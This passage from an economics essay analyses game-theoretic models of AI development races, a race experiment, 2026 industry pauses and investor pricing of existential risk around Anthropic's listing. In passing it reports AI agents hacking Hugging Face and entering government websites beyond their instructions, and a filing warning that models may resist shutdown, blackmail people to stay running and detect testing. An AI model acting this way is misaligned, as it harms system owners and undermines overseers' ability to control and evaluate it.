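Each rival therefore deploys as soon as V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π). The cost of disaster plays no part in the decision.

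Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, the follower gets none of the prize and a disaster would cost each rival $100 billion. Both rivals want to deploy once the prize exceeds $12.5 billion. If the prize is $20 billion, the leader loses an average of $14 billion and the follower an average of $20 billion, so each would rather lead. A firm with no rival would lose nothing by staying out, so it would deploy only if the prize exceeded $37.5 billion.

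Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". If the disaster would cost each rival $1 trillion instead, the upper threshold rises to $262.5 billion and the lower one stays at $12.5 billion. A costlier disaster therefore widens the range of prizes for which rivals deploy at an expected loss.

Patience makes no difference because the rivals compare leading and following at the same moment. In the model, the chance π that the AI is safe rises with time spent on safety research. If that research removes the remaining risk at 20% a year and the prize is $20 billion, the rivals deploy after about three and a half years, when the AI has a 50% chance of being safe. The timing is the same whether a disaster would cost each of them $100 billion or $1 trillion.

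The weak point in Tan's argument is that it compares leading only with following. If neither rival deployed, both would get zero, which is better than losing $14 billion. Tan leaves out this option, reasoning that the race is already under way and each rival expects the other to continue.

How much depends on that expectation is easy to check with an extension that is not in Tan's paper. Suppose that if one firm waits, its rival deploys with probability q, and otherwise nobody does. Waiting now costs only q(1 − π)D on average. If the follower gets nothing, the firm deploys when V exceeds

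(I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Threshold if disaster costs $100 billion | Threshold if disaster costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $12.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 99% | $12.75 billion | $15 billion |
| 90% | $15 billion | $37.5 billion |
| 50% | $25 billion | $137.5 billion |
| 0% | $37.5 billion | $262.5 billion |

The risk of disaster affects the decision to deploy unless the rival is certain to go ahead. When the disaster is very large, even a 10% chance that the rival will hold back triples the prize needed to justify deployment.

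Tan makes a similar point about nuclear weapons. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to refrain. Tan also discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which rivals choose whether to race before the race has begun. In that model, restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

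### Rivals who think they are safer

If each rival thinks its own AI is safer than the other's, the disaster re-enters the decision, but it speeds deployment up. Being first then has an extra benefit of

D × (π_self − π_rival)

which Tan calls the saviour premium. In the $100 billion example, suppose a firm believes its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 70%. The premium is $10 billion, which covers the whole cost of deployment. The firm would deploy an AI that earned nothing, simply to stop its rival from deploying first. The worse the disaster, the larger the premium.

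The premium would be negative for a firm that trusted its rival more than itself, and that firm would hold back. But Tan notes that the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI have all justified taking part by suggesting they would handle AI better than others.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that made everyone more worried, would not slow the race by itself. It would raise the rivals' estimate of D, which either cancels out or increases the saviour premium. It would help only if it led governments or companies to change what the rivals stand to gain or lose.

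### Liability and shared prizes

One such change is to make the leader pay a penalty that the follower doesn't pay. If the leader owes P when its AI is unsafe, and the follower gets no share of the prize, the leader's threshold rises to

(I + (1 − π)P) / π

Someone who cared equally about both rivals would count the disaster twice and deploy only when V exceeded (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π. The penalty produces the same threshold if P = 2D. In the $100 billion example, a penalty of $200 billion raises the threshold from $12.5 billion to $62.5 billion.

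Nobody could collect this penalty after human extinction. Tan therefore wants developers to deposit the money before they deploy, for example with an independent custodian, and to forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate. Tan accepts that no company could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. But a smaller penalty would still help, since one of $50 billion would double the threshold to $25 billion.

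In Tan's formula, a developer pays the penalty only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, but under the proposal it would forfeit the money for any uncertified deployment. Because that loss would be certain, a much smaller sum would be enough. In the example, losing $40 billion for certain deters as much as a 20% chance of losing $200 billion.

Another remedy is for the winner to share the prize. A larger S makes it less attractive to lead and less painful to follow. The threshold reaches the level that is best for both rivals together when

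S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

This is 40% in the example, and about 49% if the disaster would cost each rival $1 trillion. With an equal split, neither rival ever deploys, even if the AI is perfectly safe, because the leader would pay the whole cost of deployment and get the same prize as the follower. Tan considers too much delay worth accepting because lost profits, unlike extinction, are recoverable.

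### When danger makes firms slow down

Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose a speed of development again and again and can see what their rival does. Safety research also advances, at a fixed speed. As long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached, AI is harmless. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time, and it ends both firms' profits permanently. The model has four main quantities:

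- g is the speed at which safety advances, as a fraction of the firms' top speed.
- α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows from its own development at top speed.
- β is the rate at which its profit shrinks from its rival's development at top speed.
- r is the discount rate, which must be higher than α − β.

The danger is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. It may rise as capability pulls further ahead of safety. To compare different patterns of risk, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard rate that would make racing exactly as valuable to a firm as it is under the actual pattern. If R is the value of racing forever from the safety level, divided by the firm's current profit, the effective hazard is

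1/R − (r − α + β)

When two equally capable firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both slow down to the speed at which safety progresses, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but the danger disappears. Each firm gives up (1 − g)(α − β) of growth, so both prefer slowing down if the effective hazard is higher than this lost growth.

A leader that slows down against a rival that keeps racing gives up more. Its own contribution to growth falls by (1 − g)α, and it gets no relief from its rival's competition. It gains from slowing alone only if the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

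| Effective hazard | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

These numbers are hard to interpret without a unit of time, which Fudenberg and Koh leave open. Suppose it is a decade. Then a firm's own development raises its profit by 20% a year, its rival's development lowers it by 10% a year, and the cutoffs are hazards of 5% and 10% a year. A 25% chance of catastrophe, the upper end of Amodei's estimate, is about 2.9% a year if spread over ten years, and firms that cared only about their profits would race at that risk. Spread over five years, it is about 5.8% a year, and they might race or pace.

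The cutoffs would be higher if development were more profitable. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, which suggests that slowing down might cost a leading developer much more than assumed here. Faster safety research would lower the cutoffs. If g were 0.9, they would be only 1% and 2% a year, because firms would have to give up very little speed to stay safe.

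Threats don't make pacing possible at lower levels of risk. Even if both firms threaten to race forever once either breaks the truce, they can keep pacing only if pacing is worth at least as much to them as racing, so the minimum risk at which they can pace is the same as without the threat.

Above the upper cutoff, firms may still race if they start too far ahead of safety. Their existing AI remains dangerous during a pause, so they would have to give up growth for a long time before the danger passed, and a firm may decide that the wait isn't worth it.

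Even successful pacing only slows AI development, because the firms keep advancing at the speed of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh therefore offer some support for the idea that self-interest can make AI safer, but none for the idea that it will stop AI development.

### When patience helps

The discount rate doesn't appear in either cutoff. If the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the effective hazard equals that constant, so patience has no effect. Racing adds a fixed amount of growth and a fixed amount of danger each year, so giving more weight to later years doesn't change which is larger.

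Patience does matter if the danger builds up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, racing firms face a hazard that starts at zero and rises by about 3.2 percentage points a year, if the unit of time is again a decade. A patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous years. The middle row of the table is the paper's example, and the other rows use its formula with different discount rates.

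| Discount rate | Effective hazard | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 15% a year | 12.6% a year | Pacing, but not racing |
| 30% a year | 9.0% a year | Racing or pacing |
| 80% a year | 4.1% a year | Racing only |

This is the best theoretical support so far for the view that long-term investors would restrain AI developers. It depends on the danger growing as the race goes on, which seems realistic, and on a disaster costing the firms their profits. In this model, a disaster that killed many people but left the developers in business wouldn't deter them. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would pace themselves more readily if they also cared about the harm to society.

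However, danger may make people less patient. Tan summarises a 2025 paper by Growiec and Prettner, *The Paradox of Doom*, in which people who recognise a higher risk of extinction discount the future more heavily, and therefore invest less in reducing the risk. For example, at a discount rate of 5%, a benefit of $100 in twenty years is worth about $38 today. If there is also a 5% chance each year that nobody will be alive to enjoy it, it is worth about $14. A higher risk therefore makes a safety project that takes twenty years to pay off much less attractive, even though people need it more.

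In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a higher hazard makes pacing more likely. The results are compatible because firms in that model can avoid the danger by slowing down. A danger they couldn't affect, such as a nuclear war or a reckless third developer, would act like a higher discount rate. If it added 15 percentage points a year, firms in the first row of the table would behave like those in the second, and racing would become stable again. Investors who think somebody else will probably destroy the world have less reason to make their own company careful.

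### Slowing down alone

Between the two cutoffs, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the leader is exactly level with safety and slightly ahead of its rival. If the unit of time is a decade and the discount rate is 30% a year, the leader is ahead by one year of full-speed development, and its rival needs two years to catch up if the leader slows down.

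Racing straight away is worth 3.45 years of current profit to the leader. If it slows down and the rival keeps racing even after catching up, the leader has to start racing again without its lead, and gets only 3.40. If the rival slows down too, the leader gets about 3.70. The leader therefore does best to race if it is sure the rival will never slow down.

But by these figures, slowing down is worthwhile for the leader if there is more than about a 17% chance that the rival will join in. The threshold is this low partly because the leader can see what its rival does and resume racing immediately. If five rivals had to join in, and each had an independent 80% chance of doing so, there would be only a 33% chance that all of them did.

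Two equally capable firms face a harder problem, because the danger depends on whichever firm is more capable. If only one slows down, the danger is as great as before.

### Hidden progress

Restraint is also harder when firms can hide their progress. AI companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, so a company that appears to be pacing could secretly be racing. In the model, if safety advances half as fast as the firms can, a firm that secretly races for a year gains a lead equal to six months of progress at full speed. Its rival then starts racing too, but never catches up.

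With the same growth rates and a 30% discount rate, the paper's formula implies that firms facing a constant hazard of 6% a year can sustain pacing only if they detect progress within about ten and a half months. The limit rises to two years at a 7% hazard and about six years at 9%. Above 10% a year, firms can sustain pacing however long progress stays hidden, and below 5% they can't sustain it even with perfect information.

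Outside evaluators who can see what a company is developing would shorten this delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Tan expects such monitoring to help early in a race, when a company that sees its rival is years from success can take its time. Near the end, however, a company that learned it was about to lose might deploy an unsafe AI in desperation. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with a promise to share the prize.

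### Which assumptions fit AI

The models' results differ mainly because Tan assumes that the winner takes everything and that waiting doesn't reduce the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind still earns profits and can catch up. A leader that pauses also reduces the danger, at least until its rival overtakes it, and the rival may pause in response.

Today's AI market looks more like the second model. Anthropic and OpenAI both earn billions of dollars a quarter, and OpenAI regained ground within months of falling behind. If AI that improves itself gave one company a permanent lead, Tan's assumption would become more realistic. Anthropic seems to take that possibility seriously. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed.

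It is harder to say whether one company's pause would reduce the danger. If a company were two years ahead, its pause would give safety researchers time before anyone else could build something as dangerous. When several companies are within a few months of one another, a pause by one achieves little in either model unless the others respond. The disagreement is then about whether rivals respond to restraint, a question about behaviour that can't be answered with mathematics.

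### An experiment with a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They paired up online participants, who played companies competing to develop a technology. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

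The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to how often they had chosen Unsafe, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The final analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

The table compares what the players did with what they would have earned on average in a nine-round game, the expected length.

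| Maximum risk | Points each if both always chose Safe | Points each if both always chose Unsafe | Actual share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two players who always chose Unsafe did slightly better than two who always chose Safe. At 90%, the Unsafe pair did almost nine times worse, yet people chose Unsafe more than half the time. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either.

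The size of the prize helps explain this. A player could beat a rival who always chose Safe by choosing Unsafe just once. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, that one choice carried a 10% risk and raised the player's average earnings from 59 points to about 99. When a small lead wins the whole prize, a severe penalty for constant recklessness may not stop players from taking a risk occasionally.

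The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's choice in the previous round. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. This supports Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that rivals respond to each other, although it also means recklessness can spread as well as restraint.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title implies. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this effect only after their original predictions had failed. The effect was barely statistically significant in one of their two most detailed analyses and not significant in the other, and a simpler analysis gave weak evidence of the opposite effect.

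The experiment also doesn't test a shared disaster, because only winners could suffer a setback. It is closer to a race with Tan's penalty, which should deter people more than a shared disaster would. That makes the high rate of Unsafe choices discouraging. However, volunteers playing for a few pounds may be less careful than executives who could lose their companies or their lives.

### What AI companies did in 2026

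In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But Anthropic argued in its report that a laboratory pausing alone would accomplish much less, according to a summary by Fudan University. OpenAI said that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules.

The following month, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to help make pacing possible. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would apply to all of them at once and let others check their compliance. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the obstacles. About 40% of the value of the US stock market depended on expectations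 about AI, and American companies and politicians feared that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, called for developers to slow down. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little from the weak models of the time. But AI had since begun to speed up its own development, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

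Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this is a sensible place to start because it makes secret racing harder without requiring a company to give up its lead. But the first step alone doesn't slow anyone down.

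Anthropic's rivals welcomed the essay. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed in the right direction, although the details still had to be worked out. Sam Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised to give outside evaluators similar access at OpenAI.

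These statements fit the range in which both racing and pacing are stable, where each firm would like everyone to slow down but won't do so alone. But they are weak evidence, because a company that intended to race would also have reason to praise restraint, especially if that encouraged its rivals to slow down. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic confirmed in its stock market filing that it won't go beyond outside evaluators unless the rest of the industry does too.

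An agreement could also break competition law. According to Lawfare, a company that pauses on its own runs little legal risk in the United States, because the main law against restraining trade applies to agreements. Lawfare describes a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer would pause when its model failed a safety test, and others would then pause work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how firmly they commit to this. The law is therefore most tolerant of solitary pauses, though companies say these would achieve the least. Amodei acknowledges that his second step needs government support because of the legal risk of agreements.

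### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training by itself twice. In August it announced that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks while it improved security, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its largest planned training run remained on hold after that. OpenAI said the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays. Its new monitoring also added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

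In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

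These pauses are evidence against the strictest reading of Tan's argument. Tan expected warning shots like the attack on Hugging Face to change little, but OpenAI, a leading developer, responded by stopping work for a time, although its rivals hadn't agreed to do the same. It could benefit from pausing alone because much of the risk was private rather than shared. If its agents had broken into more websites, OpenAI would have faced the lawsuits and lost customers, while its competitors might have gained. Tan's model also implies that private risks like these deter developers.

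The August pause was also short, and both pauses were apparently affordable. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, even though both pauses began in the third. A few weeks without training does little harm to a company that can keep selling its existing models. A pause of a year or two, which Amodei thinks could make a large difference, would be much more expensive if rivals carried on. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's caution in August with Meta's acceleration. No frontier developer has yet stopped for a year while its competitors continued.

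## Whether long-term investors price the danger

If developers won't stop by themselves, investors would have to stop them by refusing to buy shares. Investors will refuse because of the danger only if it lowers the price they are willing to pay, and even a severe danger may lower that price only a little, for several reasons.

### How much of a disaster reaches the investor

Limited liability caps a shareholder's loss. Someone who pays $100 for shares in a company that then causes $1 trillion of damage loses $100.

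This can make dangerous gambles attractive. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is considering a risky release that has a 90% chance of making the company worth $130 billion and a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and bankrupting it. On average the shares would be worth $117 billion after the release, so the shareholders want it. If they had to pay for the damage themselves, the gamble would be worth only $17 billion to them and they would refuse it.

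Below the cap, the danger of losing everything works like a higher discount rate. At 10% a year, $100 due in ten years is worth $38.55 today. If there is also a 2% chance each year that something ruins the investment, the payment is worth

$100 × (0.98 / 1.10)^10 ≈ $31.50

The danger takes 18% off the price. An investor would still buy at $31, or would pay the original $38.55 if the company could offer about $122 instead of $100. Higher risks lower the price further but don't bring it to zero:

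| Yearly chance of ruin | Chance of ruin within ten years | Value today of $100 due in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $38.55 |
| 1% | 10% | $34.87 |
| 2% | 18% | $31.50 |
| 5% | 40% | $23.08 |
| 10% | 65% | $13.44 |

The table applies when ruin destroys this investment but not others. A disaster that kills everyone destroys the alternatives too, so it gives an investor no reason to prefer them. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's stock and bonds would then perform identically.

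An investor might still refuse to invest in the hope of making the disaster less likely. Suppose a $300 billion pension fund could lower the chance of extinction by one in a million by not buying $1 billion of shares that it expects to beat its other investments by 2%. Refusing costs the fund $20 million. The lower risk is worth about $300,000 to it, a millionth of its assets. The same reduction saves about 8,000 lives on average, but those lives don't appear in the fund's returns.

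### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 is the closest thing so far to a test of whether danger deters investors, because the company warned them in writing. Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave about 38 of 277 pages to risks when it listed in June. Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist being shut down or try to blackmail people to stay running. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports from a draft that the company also concedes its models may notice when they are being tested, which limits how well it can judge their safety.

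The number of pages is a poor measure of danger, since companies list risks partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue after losing money. Mowshowitz read the filing closely and found that it mentions existential risk only briefly. He thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company. But investors had other warnings. In September, an Anthropic researcher publicly put the chance that AI causes human extinction at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

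Anthropic nevertheless sold its shares at $83, above an initial target of $78, The Irish Times reports. The offering raised about $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The total was $119.5 billion, up from the $107 billion first reported because the banks used their option to sell extra shares.

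Investors asked for about six times as many shares as Anthropic offered, according to Business Standard. If every order reflected real demand, five-sixths of that demand could have disappeared and the company would still have sold every share, though perhaps at a lower price. The true excess was probably smaller, because investors who expect to get only part of their order have a reason to ask for more than they want.

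Most of the shares in Anthropic's IPO went to sovereign wealth funds and "long-only" investors, funds that buy shares but don't bet on prices falling, as Hughes reports in *Anthropic's IPO attracts $120 billion in retail demand, surpassing SpaceX*. Individuals received about 15%. More than half of the roughly 1,200 institutions that placed orders got nothing. Swedbank's Estonian pension funds obtained about €6.26 million of shares, and their portfolio manager considered the listing a special opportunity for pension funds, according to Äripäev's *Swedbanki pensionifondid said Anthropicu aktsiaid 6,26 miljoni euro eest* (2026).

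Hughes gives no separate figure for index funds, which hold every company in a published list in proportion to its size. They usually buy after a company has joined the list, so much of their demand adds to the orders placed before its shares start trading. If index funds end up with a fifth of the shares in Anthropic's offering, they will have bought shares worth almost $19 billion at the offer price without anyone there deciding whether Anthropic is a good or safe investment.

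Some buyers of Anthropic's shares planned to sell them, and a buyer who plans to sell within a day has no reason to think about a disaster that might happen in 2030. Before the listing, investors who expected large allocations were offering to pass on up to $500 million of shares for a fee of 3% to 5%, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic backers offer up to $500 million in IPO shares*. On the first day, investors traded $86 billion of shares. Even if every trade was at the day's highest price, that is about three-quarters as many shares as Anthropic had sold the night before, although the same share can be traded several times.

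Scarcity also helped keep the price up. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that only about 6% of the company was on offer. A small group of enthusiasts can set the price of such a small stake, whatever everyone else thinks of the danger.

The price is also compatible with very different beliefs about the danger. Take an investor who expects a share to be worth $300 in ten years if nothing goes badly wrong, and who discounts at 10%. The share is worth about $116 today if there is no danger, and $83 if there is a 28% chance of losing everything. So this investor could accept Amodei's most pessimistic estimate, a 25% chance of catastrophe, and still have reason to buy. An investor less optimistic about the business might value a share at $102 if Anthropic were safe, and at $83 given a 2% yearly chance of ruin. We can infer from the listing that the danger didn't keep enough investors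 away to matter, but not whether they thought it was small, thought it was large and bought anyway, or never considered it.

Anthropic's shares rose 17% on the first day and fell 8.5% on the second. Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026) attributes the fall to investors' gloom about AI companies in general. They seem to worry mostly about money. On the day of the listing, the governor of Ireland's central bank said investors were already questioning whether AI investment could earn strong enough returns, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank warns on AI stock risks to Ireland as Anthropic floats* (2026).

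### What long-term funds have done

Sovereign wealth funds manage more than $15 trillion, according to DW. Several of them backed Anthropic well before it listed. *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Singapore's GIC has invested more than $4.5 billion and owns about 1% of the company. Investors from Qatar and Canada joined GIC in a $13 billion funding round in 2025, according to AsianInvestor's *GIC, QIA and OTTP back Anthropic's $13bn fundraising*.

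GIC invested in Anthropic before the venture capital firm Sequoia did, and spent more. Sequoia, which also owns roughly 1% of the company, first invested at the start of 2026. Venture firms have to sell sooner than these funds do, so if a long horizon made investors wary of AI, GIC should have been the more cautious of the two. However, two investors are too few to prove anything about horizons.

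Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest, invests the country's oil income for future generations, so it is about as patient as an investor can be. Technology companies made up about 32% of its share portfolio in mid-2026, up from about 20% five years earlier. Its deputy chief executive told Observer that this concentration was "a feature of the market, not a position we've taken" (*Norway Oil Fund CEO Nicolai Tangen Pushes Back on Tech Caps*, 2026).

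The fund had little choice. The Norwegian government sets an index for it to follow and limits how far it may stray. Karin Thorburn, a finance professor who has advised the government on the fund, says its managers have almost no room to depart from the index or protect themselves against a fall (iG, *Maior fundo soberano do mundo alerta contra bolha da IA*, 2026).

The government did ask Norges Bank, the central bank, which manages the fund, about this concentration. In *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026), the bank advised against limiting the fund's holdings in any company or industry. It argued that market prices reflect investors' overall judgement of each company's prospects, and that with a limit the fund could miss some of the returns of the most successful companies. In its analysis of the years since 1994, tighter limits on single companies consistently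 produced lower returns. A limit on technology companies would also leave out companies in other industries whose share prices depend on AI.

The fund does test what would happen if AI went wrong. In the "AI correction" scenario in Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing*, the fund's shares lose 53% of their value, its bonds gain 10% because central banks cut interest rates, and the fund as a whole loses 35%. A milder version a year earlier produced a loss of 18%.

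In this scenario, however, companies spend heavily on AI and don't become more productive. The fund doesn't publish a test in which AI works too well and escapes control. It chooses scenarios by severity and probability, and explains that it leaves out some that would be catastrophic but are very unlikely. Its tests also cover only the short to medium term, although Norges Bank considers permanent loss the most relevant risk for a long-term investor.

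The fund would probably respond to an AI crash by buying shares. Its rules require it to keep about 70% of its money in shares, so it sells them after they rise and buys them after they fall. Suppose a $2 trillion fund holds 70% shares and 30% bonds, and the AI scenario happens. To get back to 70%, it would have to buy about $265 billion of shares, many of them in technology companies. Because it is patient, such a fund provides money to companies that other investors have abandoned.

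AkademikerPension, a $25 billion Danish pension fund, refused to buy SpaceX shares at the June listing, as Schwartzkopff reports in *Danish pension fund blacklists SpaceX over 'catastrophic governance'*. It calculated that SpaceX was worth no more than $1 trillion, while the company wanted at least $1.8 trillion, and it objected to Elon Musk's control of the votes. It did not cite the danger of AI as a reason. The fund also excluded SpaceX from the part of its portfolio that follows an index, so index investors can refuse a company. But it said it would like to own SpaceX's technology at the right price and on better terms, and it expected to hold OpenAI through the index after OpenAI lists.

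AkademikerPension, a long-term investor, stayed out of SpaceX's offering because it thought the shares were too expensive. It may have been right, since the shares fell below their offer price within about six weeks. By then SpaceX had already raised $86.2 billion, and Norway's fund, also a long-term investor, had bought shares in the offering, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF*.

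New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who oversees pension funds worth about $330 billion, objected to Anthropic's listing on safety grounds. In October he asked the company to delay it until it had dealt with what he called "unprecedented risks", according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*. Anthropic went ahead five weeks later. Levine had little leverage, because his funds had only about $7 million in Anthropic, or 0.002% of their assets. His office also said the funds would automatically become long-term investors once Anthropic joined the index they follow, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns* reports. Ten state attorneys general made a similar point in May, writing that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s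 Public Offering* (2026).

Shareholders who can't sell can try to change a company's behavior by voting. In May 2026, Levine and the heads of two other large public pension systems, with more than $1 trillion between them, objected that SpaceX's plans for its voting shares would take away this influence, according to the NYC Comptroller (2026). At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg casts about 61% of the votes, all ten shareholder proposals failed that month, according to The Business Times. Anthropic's founders also control a majority of the votes in their company.

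### Owners of the whole market

In theory, a fund that owns a little of every company should care about damage to any of them. Suppose a fund owns 1% of all listed companies, which are together worth $100 trillion and include an AI developer worth $1.5 trillion. Suppose also that a year's pause would cut the developer's value by 20%, but would lower by one percentage point the chance of a disaster that halves the value of every company.

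The pause costs the fund $3 billion, 20% of its $15 billion stake in the developer. It saves the fund $5 billion on average by making a $500 billion loss from the disaster less likely, so the fund should want the pause. An investor who owned only $15 billion of the developer's shares would lose the same $3 billion but gain less than $0.1 billion from the lower risk, so that investor should oppose it. The fund's case for the pause is even stronger if the developer's customers move to rivals in the meantime, because the fund owns the rivals too.

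American state and city finance officials take a similar view in *State Officials' Letter to Asset Managers* (Cohen, Ma and colleagues, 2025). They argue that public pension funds bear the consequences of risks that companies fail to manage. The 100 largest companies make up more than 70% of the American stock market by value, so many funds can't realistically avoid owning them. The officials conclude that such funds must use their votes and put pressure on managers. Their examples of neglected risks are climate change, governance and supply chains.

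This theory gives patient investors a reason to want slower development, but not a reason to refuse to invest. A fund that sells its stake in the developer is just as exposed to the disaster as before and no longer has a vote. To get the pause, the fund in the example would have to persuade the owners of the other 99% of the shares, some of whom own little else. It would also bear the whole cost of a campaign while receiving 1% of the benefit. And under this theory, investors care only about damage that lowers company profits, so a disaster that killed many people without hurting business would give them hardly any reason to want a pause.

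### What interest rates might reveal

Share prices are a poor guide to fears of extinction, but interest rates might be a better one. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online essay in early 2023 that people have little reason to save if they expect to die soon or expect AI to make them very rich. Either way, there is less money to lend, so interest rates rise.

Economists summarise this in a formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

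r = ρ + σg

Here g is the growth rate of the economy, σ measures how strongly people prefer steady spending to having little now and a lot later, and ρ is how much they discount the future for other reasons, including the chance that they won't live to see it. With σ = 1, ρ = 1% and growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. If people instead came to expect a 2% yearly chance of extinction, ρ would rise by two percentage points and the rate would be 5%. If they expected a 25% chance of extinction spread over ten years, the rate would be about 5.9%.

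Actual rates were much lower. The real rate on 30-year US government debt was 1.6% at the end of 2022. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year bond that paid 2.4% a year less than inflation. Chow and colleagues concluded that either markets didn't expect AI to transform or end the world within 30 to 50 years, or they were badly wrong.

They also checked the theory against past data. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the following ten years or more. But the data cover only a few decades, during which rates and growth both fell, possibly for largely unrelated reasons. Evidence about deadly risks is thinner. Some studies found that during the Cold War, people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. Another found that during the Cuban missile crisis, share prices fell further for companies based in cities that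 Soviet missiles were more likely to hit. Investors can evidently price a catastrophe when it threatens some companies more than others.

The studies Chow and colleagues find most convincing are about individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In both cases, expecting to live longer made people invest more, which doesn't support the view that patient people would hold back.

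The argument from interest rates assumes that well-informed investors would correct rates that were too low. They could do so by betting that rates will rise, a bet that pays off because existing bonds lose value when rates go up. For example, if the real rate went from 1.6% to 3.6%, a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end would lose about 44% of its value, and a trader who had bet against it would make a large profit.

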